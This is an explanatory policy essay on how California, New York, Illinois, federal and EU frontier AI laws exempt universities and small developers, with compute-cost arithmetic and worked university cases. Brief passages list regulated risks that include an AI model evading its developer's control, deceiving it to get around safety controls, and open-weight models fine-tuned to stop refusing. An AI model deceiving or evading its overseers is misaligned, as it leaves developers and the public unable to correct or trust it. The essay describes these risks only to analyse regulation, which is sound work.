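# Exemptions for academic and non-commercial models in AI safety law

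## What AI safety laws require, and what an exemption removes

Exemptions for academic and non-commercial models are clauses in AI safety laws that free some developers of very large AI models from some or all of the duties that other developers have. They raise the question of whether a university that trains a very large model but never sells it should have the same duties as a company. Lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have answered differently, largely because they disagreed about what justifies an exemption.

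The main laws and bills are these:

- Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill of direct safety mandates, after the 2024 legislative session.
- Newsom signed a milder successor, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, as DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) records.
- New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, and Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives 1 January 2027 as its start.
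- Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026).
- Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in committee.
- The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, by the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

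State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both California measures. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes the second as a step back from regulating how developers operate and towards requiring them to disclose their practices. The federal bill would bar states from imposing their own new requirements on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets of this provision.

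### Which models the laws cover

All of these measures concern foundation models, the kind of AI model behind chatbots and coding agents. *California SB 53* (2025), archived in AGORA, defines a foundation model as one trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. Such a model consists mostly of weights, which are numbers, often hundreds of billions of them. Training adjusts the weights, and they determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, so the duties include protecting them from theft. A developer can also publish the weights, which lets anyone run and alter the model.

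Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight for each token of training data, where a token is a word or part of a word. A model with one trillion weights, trained on 17 trillion tokens, would need 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 operations, or about 10^26.

California, New York and Illinois all define a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. California's SB 53 counts the original training run together with later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and it covers a developer as soon as it starts such a run, before the model is finished. In July 2026, Crowell & Moring wrote that a handful of models were above the threshold, and cited projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The EU threshold is ten times lower. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose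 model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk.

*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, written soon after the SB 1047 veto, gives practical reasons for basing thresholds on training compute, the number of operations used to train a model: capabilities tend to rise with compute, outsiders can verify the figure, and a developer can estimate it before training begins. But the paper also notes that compute is only a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and that better algorithms keep making it possible to build capable models below any fixed threshold.

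Whether a law covers a model can depend on its subject matter as well as its size. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since rescinded, set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousand times lower than its general threshold. SB 53 and the RAISE Act have no separate threshold for biological models. Both laws cover only models with generality of output, so they probably wouldn't apply to a model trained only on DNA or protein sequences, whatever its size.

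### What 10^26 operations cost

The cost of a frontier model determines whether a university is likely to build one, and it also nearly became a legal test. The amended SB 1047 would have covered a newly trained model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices, according to the California State Assembly's *SB 1047* analysis.

The cost estimate depends on chip speed, utilisation rate and rental price. Nvidia's data sheet for the H100, a widely rented though no longer new chip, lists a peak of about 989 trillion operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training. No training run reaches that peak, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. Meta's engineers reported reaching 38 to 43 per cent of it when they trained Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weights model, in 2024, so 40 per cent is a reasonable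 estimate. The assumed rental price is $2 per chip per hour, though actual rates vary considerably by provider and contract length.

- Effective speed: 989 × 10^12 × 0.40 ≈ 3.96 × 10^14 operations per second
- Chip time: 10^26 ÷ (3.96 × 10^14) ≈ 2.53 × 10^11 seconds ≈ 70 million hours
- Rent: 70 million hours × $2 ≈ $140 million

At $3 an hour, renting the chips comes to about $210 million, and the total would fall to $100 million only if the price dropped to roughly $1.42. A cluster of 20,000 chips would need almost five months. Meta's records for Llama 3.1 405B allow a rough check. That model took 3.8 × 10^25 operations and 30.84 million H100-hours, so 10^26 operations would take about 81 million hours, or $162 million at $2 an hour. *Legal Considerations* also put the cost above $100 million in 2024, and expected it to keep falling as computing gets cheaper. Newer chips and lower-precision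 arithmetic both lower the cost. The full cost would be higher than the estimate, which covers one successful run and leaves out staff, data, experiments and failed attempts.

By the same arithmetic, a model at the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million to train, which a well-funded academic consortium could plausibly pay. A university would find it much harder to fund a model at the US threshold from its own budget, though public computing projects may change this. SB 53 creates a consortium to design CalCompute, which the California Legislature's *SB 53* analysis describes as a public cloud platform for expanding AI research.

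### The usual duties

The US duties mainly concern "catastrophic risk". SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's or user's control. Harm from information already public elsewhere in similar form does not count.

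The heaviest duty is to write, publish and follow a safety framework, which applies to large frontier developers, meaning those above a financial threshold. The framework must explain how the developer decides whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about them, how it secures unreleased weights and how it would respond to an incident. It must also cover internal use, including of models that are never released. Developers choose most of the content themselves, but they are legally bound by what they choose. Under the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one if a large frontier developer breaks its own framework. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would go further and have a Commerce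 Department official set minimum requirements.

Large developers assess risks under their frameworks and must summarise the assessments and their results when they release a model. In California and New York, they must also send the state a summary of risks from internal use, by default every three months. Neither state prescribes a particular test for dangerous capabilities.

The basic transparency report requires much less. It lists the developer's website and contact details, the model's release date, languages and types of output, its intended uses, and any general restrictions. A developer can put all this in the model card, the descriptive document that commonly accompanies a release. The duty applies when the developer deploys the model, which means making it available to a third party. Giving access mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count as deployment.

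Every frontier developer must report incidents, whether or not it is a large one. In California and New York, reportable incidents include theft of weights or loss of control of a model, if either results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises that risk. The FRONTIER Act drops the injury condition, so any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights would be reportable, which would make a real difference to a university with many visitors and an open network.

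Audits are the newest duty. From 2028, Illinois requires each large frontier developer to have a yearly audit by an independent auditor with no financial stake in it. The federal bill would require a similar annual audit. For the largest developers, it would also add a licensed "independent verification organization" that reports at least every six months.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act bill |
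|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test for "large" | Over $500m revenue in a year | Same | Same | Over $50m revenue and at least $1bn AI spending in 36 months |
| Safety framework | Large only | Large only | Large only | Large only |
| Basic transparency report | All | All | All | All |
| Incident report | All, 15 days | All, 72 hours | All, 72 hours | All, 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Large only | Large only |

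All four shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours when an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. The commentary leaves the Illinois start dates slightly unclear. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* dates most of the act to 1 January 2027 and only the audits to 2028, while Crowell & Moring date the framework duty to 2028 as well.

The EU's list overlaps with this one, but its duties begin at a lower threshold. Every provider of a general-purpose model must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with systemic risk must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against intrusion. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) also lists adversarial testing,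 in which these providers deliberately try to make the model misbehave.

### Full and partial relief

The value of an exemption to a university depends on the duties it removes, which vary a great deal. In California, a university with revenue under $500 million that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations and keeps the weights to itself does not have to write a framework. It also owes no transparency report, because it has not deployed the model. It must still report critical safety incidents and must not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a complete exemption would remove little more than these two duties. The revenue test counts all of an institution's gross revenue, not just revenue from the model. For a university above the threshold, a complete exemption would remove the framework, the internal-use summaries and all other duties.

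New York's university clause, which begins "nothing in this article shall apply to", is a full exemption within its scope. The revenue thresholds only reduce a developer's duties, since a developer below them is still a frontier developer. The EU's relief for free open-source models is also partial. According to Hogan Lovells, it removes the two documentation duties but keeps the copyright policy and the training summary. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer in the lowest tier would still be subject to emergency orders, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend development or even internal use of a model after finding an imminent catastrophic risk.

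### Four grounds for an exemption

An exemption can depend on what the model can do, who built it, what the work is for, or money. SB 53 contains useful criteria for comparing these conditions. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the act's definitions, and must consider whether developers can tell before training that they are covered, how complicated it is to determine coverage, and whether outsiders can verify it.

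Of the possible grounds for an exemption, capability is the most closely tied to the danger. Early drafts of SB 1047 used it in a "limited duty exemption" for developers who could show that a model had no hazardous capability. But nobody can test a model before it exists, and *Legal Considerations* notes that a frontier model's capabilities are hard to predict before development and may not be known immediately afterward.

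An exemption based on the developer's identity is far easier to apply. New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state, to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models, along with the public Empire AI consortium. Anyone can check accreditation before training starts, but accreditation gives no information about the model, so a university's model could be exempt while a start-up's model with identical weights is regulated.

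An exemption based on purpose depends on what people intend to do with the model. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* quotes the Act's exclusion of models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they are placed on the market. A developer knows its purpose early on, but outsiders have more trouble verifying it, and it can change quickly even if the model's weights stay the same.

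A law can set a financial threshold for the model, as SB 1047 did with its $100 million training cost, or for the developer, as the revenue and spending tests now in use do. Accounts are simple to check, and the preceding year's revenue is known before training begins. It is less clear what the test is meant to measure. California's legislature wrote that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but conceded in the same findings that their models "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future, so its test reflects a judgement about who can bear the paperwork. The FRONTIER Act treats money more as evidence of danger. Officials could raise its thresholds, but never lower them, to cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and leave out the rest. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, Representative Scott Franklin defended tying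 coverage to research and development investment because it would reach only the handful of companies that build the most powerful models. A 10^26-operation training run costing $140 million is about a seventh of the bill's $1 billion spending threshold, so a university could train several frontier models in three years and stay in the lowest tier.

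## The limited duty exemption in California's SB 1047

From February to June 2024, the text of SB 1047 exempted developers from most of its duties for any model they could show had no hazardous capability. The exemption did not depend on who the developer was or whether they meant to sell the model. Universities would probably still have benefited, because the exemption was easiest to claim for a model less capable than one already shown to be safe.

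### How the wording changed

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), as Senator Wiener introduced it on 7 February, called the limited duty exemption a "positive safety determination". Before training a covered model, a developer had to decide whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. A developer who could not make this determination could still train the model, but only with a long list of safeguards in place.

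Before it was amended in April, the bill required developers only to find out whether they could make a positive safety determination, a point opponents tended to miss. On 5 April, the California Chamber of Commerce's news service, CalChamber (2024), described the bill as requiring developers to make that determination before training, and called its requirements infeasible. Eleven days later an amended version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), changed "shall" to "may" and renamed the mechanism a "limited duty exemption", making clear that it was optional.

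Two other changes made the exemption safer to claim. By 20 March the bill protected developers who made an honest mistake (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2024). The California Legislature's text of 5 June then replaced "reasonably exclude the possibility" with "provide reasonable assurance", and added that this "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". Auditors also use "reasonable assurance" to mean a high but not absolute level of confidence. The new wording sounds easier to satisfy, but a court might have read both versions the same way, since the old one also included "reasonably".

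| | 7 February | 16 April | 5 June | Final bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Positive safety determination | Limited duty exemption | Limited duty exemption | No exemption |
| Decision before training | Required | Optional | Optional | None |
| Standard | Reasonably exclude the possibility | Reasonably exclude the possibility | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care, as a duty on all |
| Protection for honest error | No | Yes | Yes | None needed |
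| New models covered | Over 10^26 operations, or similar performance | Over 10^26 operations, or similar performance to a 2024 model of that size | Over 10^26 operations and over $100m | Same as 5 June |

### Which models and which harms

Until June, a model could be covered because of its performance, even if its training used fewer than 10^26 operations. This accounted for better algorithms, which can reach the same performance with less computation. It also meant that a university might one day have trained a covered model for far less than $100 million. The 5 June text ruled this out by replacing the performance test with the cost test.

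In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, Zvi Mowshowitz, an AI newsletter writer who supported the bill, objected strongly to this change. Computing gets cheaper, so $100 million buys more operations each year, and larger and larger models are exempt. He also thought academics had no grounds for complaint after the change, since anyone able to spend that much on one model could afford to comply.

Derivative models, meaning copies and modified versions of somebody else's model, were outside most of the bill's duties from the beginning, and the original developer remained responsible for them. The first drafts did not limit how much further training a derivative model could receive, so a developer could have taken a small open model, trained it for ten times as long and called the result a derivative. Under the 5 June text, fine-tuning with more than 25 per cent of the original training compute produced a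 new model with its own developer. Most academic projects that adapt an existing large model would have fallen well below that figure.

A hazardous capability was the ability to enable any of these harms:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- at least $500 million of damage from a model acting autonomously in a way that would be criminal for a human
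- other threats to public safety of comparable severity

The harm also had to be significantly harder to cause without a covered model. At first, the comparison was with a world that had no covered models. That test was easy to meet, because a good general assistant makes almost any project easier, including a crime. From 5 June, the comparison was with a world that already had the exempt models, so a developer had to consider only what its own model added.

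The new baseline also had a weakness. Each model in a series could be only slightly more helpful to a weapon-maker than the last exempt one. Because no model would make the harm significantly easier than its predecessor did, each could qualify in turn, even if the last was far more dangerous than the first. The requirement that a model not "come close" to a hazardous capability might have prevented this, but the bill did not specify how close a model could come.

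### Claiming the exemption before training

A developer could claim the exemption at two points. The earlier one was before training began, and under the 5 June text it worked like this:

1. The developer took account of all "covered guidance", which meant relevant guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and from a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, as well as industry best practice.
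2. It compared the planned model with an existing one. The planned model had to be likely to score lower on every relevant benchmark, and to have equal or lesser general capability. The existing model had to be either one that already had an exemption, or one outside the law that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities".
3. It sent the Frontier Model Division a certificate, under penalty of perjury, giving the basis for its decision.
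4. It trained the model. If the claim turned out to be wrong, the developer had to report the error within 30 days of finishing training and stop operating the model until it had the ordinary safeguards in place. It then counted as having complied.

The comparison in step 2 let a developer make a claim about a model that did not exist yet. The developer only had to predict that the new model would be weaker than another whose abilities people already knew, not exactly what the new model could do.

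The drafting left gaps, however. The text referred to the benchmarks "relevant under subdivision (f)", the definition of a covered model, but the 5 June amendments had just deleted the benchmarks from that definition. The Frontier Model Division was to issue guidance on benchmarks by July 2026, which would eventually have filled this gap. The Division's duties did not include publishing a register of exempt models, so a university might have struggled to find out which models it could use for comparison. The text also did not specify what happened to a developer's exemption if it rested on another developer's exemption that proved invalid.

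General benchmarks, such as tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge, were also an imperfect guide to these harms. A model that a university trained on an unusually large share of virology data could score lower than an exempt model on every such benchmark, yet give more help with a biological weapon. The developer would still have needed reasonable assurance that the model was not hazardous, so passing the comparison should not have been enough. But the comparison was the only method the bill specified for use before training, and a busy developer could easily have treated it as the whole test.

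### Claiming it after training

A developer who could not make the comparison, or chose not to, could train the model under the ordinary safeguards and then test it. If the tests gave reasonable assurance that the model had no hazardous capability, the exemption applied from then on. The developer had to send the state its methods and results, again under penalty of perjury.

The tests had to leave a "reasonable margin for safety" and allow for later modifications, including fine-tuning the model, giving it new tools or data, combining it with other software, and removing its safeguards. A capability counted as hazardous even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model to bring it out. A model that could give instructions for making a nerve agent but had been trained to refuse such requests would therefore have failed. This matters most for open-weight models, since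 anyone who downloads one can train it to stop refusing.

An exemption was unreasonable, and did not last, if the developer had wrongly concluded that its model qualified because it overlooked a foreseeable risk or a foreseeable weakness in its testing. A risk was foreseeable if, by the time of release, NIST, the Frontier Model Division, a testing body that either of them cited, or another developer of a comparable model had identified it. A university would therefore have had to follow other developers' findings closely.

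The protection for honest mistakes covered only errors that a developer reported within 30 days of finishing training. The most worrying discoveries may come months later, when many more people have tried the model. The developer could still have argued that nobody had foreseen the problem. If it lost, it faced a civil penalty for a first violation of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the training compute, or up to $17 million if that compute cost $170 million.

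The developer of an exempt model no longer had to report the theft of the model's weights, but still had to report any unauthorised use of a hazardous capability and any unsafe autonomous behaviour that materially raised the risk of harm.

### Where commercial status came in

None of these steps required a developer to say whether it was a business. A developer was any "person" who created, owned or was otherwise responsible for a model, and a free model went through the same procedure as one for sale. Commercial use did matter elsewhere in the bill. For example, a developer selling access to a covered model had to publish its prices. From March, the bill also expressly allowed operators of large computing clusters to give academic institutions free or discounted access.

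The bill may have accidentally exempted some universities. Its definition of "person" included individuals, corporations and "any other nongovernmental organization", and this wording survived into the final version. A state university, unlike a private one such as Stanford, could have argued that it was a governmental body and therefore not a developer. The argument might have failed, since the University of California's governing board is legally a corporation.

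### Two university models

Suppose a private university plans a model that will need 1.2 × 10^26 operations. At the rental price used earlier, the computing would cost about $170 million, so the model is covered. A company has already released an exempt model that scores 88 per cent on a benchmark of general knowledge, 75 on mathematics and 62 on programming. The university predicts from smaller trial runs that its own model will score 81, 70 and 55. It also checks that nothing in its training data is likely to give the model unusual skill in a dangerous field. It certifies these findings, gets the exemption and starts training, without having to write a safety protocol or build a shutdown system.

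Training then goes better than planned, and the programming score is 64. The claim was wrong, even though the other two scores are lower than the company's. The university has 30 days to report the error and must stop running the model until the ordinary safeguards are in place. It can then test the model for hazardous capabilities and try to qualify again.

Suppose instead that the university expects its model to score 90 on general knowledge, higher than any existing model. No exempt model can beat it on every benchmark, so the university can't use that comparison to claim the exemption. Before training, it has to protect the weights against theft, including by well-resourced attackers, and be able to shut the model down promptly. It also has to write a safety protocol with tests detailed enough for outsiders to repeat, and put senior staff in charge of following it. If an unreasonable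 risk of catastrophic harm remains, the university may not start training.

After training, the university tests the model for hazardous capabilities. If the tests find none, the model gets the exemption, and other developers can use it as the comparison for their weaker models. If they find one, the university must add further safeguards before any "commercial, public, or widespread use". It could avoid that step by keeping the model in the laboratory, but it would still have to maintain its security and shutdown measures and send the state a yearly certificate of compliance. The chief technology officer or a more senior corporate officer must sign the certificate, and few universities could easily identify who holds such a position.

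Companies and universities would have had the same obligations under the bill. The first developer to reach a new level of capability would have had to pay for the safeguards and testing, and those who followed could have relied on the result. Universities rarely train the most capable model in the world, so they could usually have relied on another developer's testing.

### Can a developer certify that a capability is absent?

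Critics thought the exemption's requirements were impossible to meet. A test that finds no dangerous capability may only show that the testers lacked skill or time. Developers also had to leave a margin for later modification, which was harder still because people keep inventing ways to get more out of a finished model, and a developer cannot test methods that do not exist yet. It seemed reckless to these critics for a developer to certify under penalty of perjury that a model qualified.

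Some of this fear came from misreading the bill. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) lists both the required level of confidence and the meaning of perjury among the points that opponents misrepresented. Perjury in California means wilfully stating something one knows to be false, so a developer who tested carefully and got the wrong answer would not have committed it. A developer who doubted its own tests could keep the safeguards and not sign anything.

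The objection is still serious for a model that sets a new record, because the developer would have had only its own tests to rely on, and "reasonable assurance" left a lot of room for disagreement about how much testing was enough. It is much weaker for a model that trails an existing safe one, because the developer would only have had to show that its model was less capable. Shortly before the exemption disappeared, Mowshowitz wrote that the bill had done an "excellent job" of sparing harmless models, since a developer behind the frontier of safe models only had to point that out. I think he underrated the problem of specialised models, but he was right about ordinary general-purpose ones.

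### Why the Assembly committee removed it

The exemption ended on 18 June 2024. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) proposed abolishing it in an analysis of the bill. Wiener accepted this and the committee's other amendments, according to a hearing transcript published by CalMatters.

The committee's first reason was that developers had to assess a model before it existed. It quoted the California Chamber of Commerce, which said the bill put developers in a "perpetual catch-22" because they could not qualify for the exemption without testing the model, and could not train a model to test without first qualifying. The provision was confusing, but the second claim was wrong. Any developer with the safeguards in place could train a covered model without an exemption, then test it and qualify afterwards.

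The committee's second reason was one of principle. It wrote that the bill was "predicated on the notion that advanced AI models are inherently risky" above a certain amount of compute, so fully exempting some of them made little sense. This argument depends on compute being a reliable sign of danger, and the committee conceded in the same analysis that models trained with 10^26 operations "may end up being completely harmless". Its answer was to let the Frontier Model Division change the compute threshold from 2027. That could have freed a whole class of harmless models at once, but only after the state had acted, whereas the exemption would have let a developer free a single model as soon as it had the evidence.

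Some of the bill's supporters regretted the removal of the exemption, arguing that it made compliance more expensive without making anyone safer. A shutdown system and a security programme protect against very little if the model is weaker in every relevant way than one already in wide use and known to be harmless. The cost would have fallen mainly on developers behind the frontier, who could no longer claim an exemption before starting training.

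The committee also had a reasonable case. Developers would have certified their own models as exempt, and a developer who was wrong would have had weaker security around a dangerous model. Applying the same duties to every covered model would have given some protection against that mistake. The value of that protection depends on how often developers would have been wrong, which nobody could measure because the exemption never came into force. The supporters' argument seems stronger for a general-purpose model well behind the frontier, but the committee's caution is easier to defend for a specialised or record-setting model.

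### What replaced it

The Legislature amended the bill again on 20 June, 3 July, 19 August and 22 August (LegiScan, *Bill Texts*, 2024), and both houses had passed it by 29 August. The California Legislature's enrolled text, which went to the governor, required every developer of a covered model to take "reasonable care" to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Earlier drafts had described roughly the same harm as the result of a hazardous capability.

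Before training, developers had to secure the model, be able to shut it down and publish a safety protocol. From 2026 they also had to hire an outside auditor every year. Further duties applied before a developer used the model for a purpose "not exclusively related to the training or reasonable evaluation" of that model or to legal compliance, or made it available for "commercial or public, or foreseeably public, use". The developer first had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, keep a record of its tests and put suitable safeguards in place. It could not use or release the model in these ways if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained.

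For a university with a covered model, the duties would have varied as follows:

| What the university does | Safeguards before training, and audits | Risk assessment before use | Compliance statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains and evaluates the model only | Yes | No | No |
| Uses it privately for other research | Yes | Yes | Once, within 30 days of first use |
| Publishes the weights free of charge | Yes | Yes | Yearly |
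| Sells access | Yes | Yes | Yearly |

The last two rows are the same, so giving a model away would not have reduced a developer's duties. For a university, the important distinction was between evaluating a model and using it. A group measuring how often its model made errors would have been evaluating it. A chemistry department using the same model to search for new catalysts would probably have triggered the risk assessment, even if nobody outside the university had access to the model. Some work would have been hard to classify, such as experiments on the model's internal workings meant to advance science in general.

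One narrow exemption remained, for cases where the duties would strictly conflict with a federal government contract. The final bill also replaced the 25 per cent rule for modified models with a fixed threshold. Fine-tuning a covered model produced a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. By the earlier calculation, that many operations would have cost about $42 million, so only the compute threshold would have mattered in practice.

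Under the final bill, a developer whose tests showed that its model had limited capabilities could still argue that reasonable care required only modest safeguards. It could not use those results to gain a full exemption, and it still had to pay for the protocol and the yearly audit.

### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it singled out models by their size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous, and that the bill took no account of whether people used a system in a high-risk setting.

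The limited duty exemption would have answered only part of Newsom's objection. It could have exempted large models that were harmless, but the bill still would not have covered small models that were dangerous. His argument also gives little support to an exemption for universities or non-commercial developers, because a developer's status doesn't show what its model can do or where people will use it. Wiener did not bring the limited duty exemption back in SB 53 the following year.

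## Exemptions for universities and for developers with little revenue or spending

After the veto of SB 1047, American lawmakers stopped trying to exempt individual models for being harmless. Their later measures exempt certain kinds of institutions, or developers below a financial threshold. Of the California, New York and Illinois laws, only New York's explicitly exempts universities. The 74-page federal FRONTIER Act bill has no clause on academia.

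### New York's first wording

The New York State Senate's 2025 bill S6953-A exempted academic research through its definition of a large developer. Accredited colleges and universities "shall not be considered large developers" to the extent that they were engaging in academic research. Any other developer counted as large if it had spent more than $5 million on computing for a single frontier model and more than $100 million on frontier models altogether.

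All the bill's duties fell on large developers, or on people about to train a model that would make them one. Universities doing research were in neither group, so they were completely exempt for that work, wherever they were located. The duties were also much heavier than the ones that start in 2027. A large developer could not deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, had to hire an auditor every year, and faced a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation. "Deploy" included using one's own model for anything other than development, evaluation or legal compliance, so without the exemption, a university with a covered model would have needed a written safety protocol before its chemists could use it.

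Few universities would have needed the exemption, because few could spend $100 million on computing. The bill's definition of frontier models also included cheaper ones made by distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one. Academic groups often use distillation, but a group that had distilled one model for a few thousand dollars would still have been far below both spending thresholds.

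### The current wording

The amendment of March 2026 repealed and replaced this article. The old exemption only prevented a university from counting as "large", so under the new article it would have left universities with the lighter duties of an ordinary frontier developer. New York State Senate's *Section 1426* (2026) instead exempts accredited colleges and universities "in New York state" from the whole article, to the extent that they do academic research "regarding artificial intelligence models".

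The article does not define "accredited". Accrediting bodies in the United States mainly review a college's teaching, finances and governance, and do not inspect how it secures a computing cluster. Accreditation is therefore very little evidence that an institution can handle a dangerous model safely, though it is good evidence that the institution is a genuine university.

The words "to the extent" mean that the exemption covers particular activities, not everything the institution does. A university could be exempt when its computer scientists study a model but not when its hospital uses the same model to answer patients' questions. For the hospital's use, the university would have any duties that apply to a developer of its size.

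The phrase "regarding artificial intelligence models" is new and probably narrows the exemption. In 2025, any academic research qualified. Now the research has to be about AI models, which fits a study of why a model makes mistakes much better than a search for new catalysts that uses one. A university could argue that training a frontier model is always research regarding AI models. That seems right for the training itself, but less convincing for several years of chemistry research done with the model afterwards.

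"Academic research" is also undefined, and the hardest case is publication of a model's weights. Scholars normally publish their results, so a university could reasonably treat releasing a model as the last step of its research. If a court agreed, the university could put a frontier model on the internet without publishing a transparency report or having to tell the state about later incidents. If the court disagreed, the exemption would end once other people could use the model. The New York State Legislature authorized a new office in the Department of Financial Services to adopt rules for the article, and a rule on this point would help universities more than any other.

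A university does not have to apply for the exemption or notify anyone that it is using it. The office will publish a list of large frontier developers that have filed with it, but an exempt university files nothing, so the state could easily be unaware that a university in New York had trained a frontier model.

### Universities outside New York

The words "in New York state" are also new, and they exclude universities elsewhere from the exemption. The RAISE Act covers models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. If a university in Boston trains a model in Massachusetts and keeps it there, the act does not apply. If it publishes the weights and a company in Manhattan runs them, the model is operating in New York, and the university is not exempt. Columbia, which is in New York, could release the same model as part of its research and remain exempt, if publication counts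 as research.

A university with its main campus in Boston and a smaller one in Manhattan could argue that it is "in New York state" too. The text does not specify whether a branch is enough, or whether the research has to take place in the state.

The exemption's location limit is easy to miss. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a client summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the exemption as covering accredited colleges and universities engaged in academic research, but doesn't mention location.

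This preference for local universities may also be unconstitutional. The US Supreme Court has long held that the Constitution limits states' power to favour local interests over outside ones in interstate commerce. It applied this rule to non-profits in *Camps Newfound/Owatonna v. Town of Harrison* (1997), when it struck down a Maine tax exemption that excluded charities serving mainly people from other states. New York could answer that it supervises its own universities in other ways and cannot supervise those in Massachusetts. The outcome of a challenge is hard to predict, and a university might find it cheaper to publish the report than to sue.

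New York's exemption for universities applies only to New York's law, and Morrison Foerster point out that California's SB 53 does not expressly limit itself to developers based in California. A New York university that released a model's weights worldwide could therefore be exempt in New York but still have to publish a transparency report under SB 53.

### Institutes, Empire AI and joint projects

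An independent research institute is not exempt, even if its work is indistinguishable from a university's. The non-profit Simons Foundation funds the Flatiron Institute in Manhattan, whose scientists publish in the same journals as university researchers. The institute is not a college or university, so it would have to comply with the act if it trained a frontier model.

Empire AI is a partnership of New York universities and research institutions, including Flatiron, with a shared computing centre in Buffalo. The act exempts the consortium whether or not it is doing research, so its exemption is broader than a university's. But the text mentions only the consortium and a related institute, not their members. If Flatiron's scientists trained a model on Empire AI's computers, whether the exemption applied would depend on who had "trained, or initiated the training of" the model. A project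 that the consortium ran itself would be exempt, but a Flatiron project that only used the consortium's computers probably would not be.

A university's exemption does not extend to its partners, so a company that trains a model with a university is itself a frontier developer. If the company's revenue exceeds $500 million, it must have a safety framework that covers the joint model, and the public would learn roughly as much as if the company had worked alone. A company that only donates computing time has a good argument that it has not trained the model.

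Sponsored research is harder to classify. A company might pay a university $200 million to train a model to the company's specification, with the university's staff doing all the work. The company has arguably initiated the training, and would then owe the usual duties. If a court took the narrower view that only the university had trained the model, a company could avoid the act by paying a university to train its model. The 2025 bill partly guarded against this by making anyone who acquired full rights in a model its large developer, but the 2026 article has no equivalent.

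The definition of "person" may help close this gap because it includes a "group of persons acting in concert". The state could then treat the company and the university as a single developer. That group would not be an accredited university, so it might have no exemption.

### The $500 million revenue test

The $500 million threshold that California, New York and Illinois share applies to the combined gross revenue of a developer and its affiliates in the preceding calendar year.

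At first, SB 53 put its full duties on every developer that had used more than 10^26 operations, regardless of revenue. After early July 2025, when the bill still took that form, a committee proposed a threshold of $100 million in annual revenue "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups", according to the California Legislature's analysis. Developers below the threshold would have had no duties, because the bill then imposed duties only on large developers. By September, the threshold had risen to $500 million in response to opponents' concerns, according to a later analysis by the Legislature, and the bill included a short list of duties for developers below it.

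The July version also guarded against setting the threshold too high. If the attorney general found that developers with fewer resources might create substantial catastrophic risk, he or she had to report this promptly to the Legislature and propose a way to manage it. The September version replaced the attorney general's role with a yearly review of the definitions by the Department of Technology. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) lists which companies to cover among the choices California still faces as it puts SB 53 into practice.

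The revenue test is harder to apply to universities than to most companies. Tuition, research grants and hospital bills all count, even though they have little to do with AI. Many private research universities with hospitals take in several billion dollars a year. The laws do not specify whether investment gains on an endowment count as revenue, which could determine whether a smaller university with a large endowment is exempt. Universities also tend to end their fiscal year in June, so they would have to recalculate their revenue for the calendar year.

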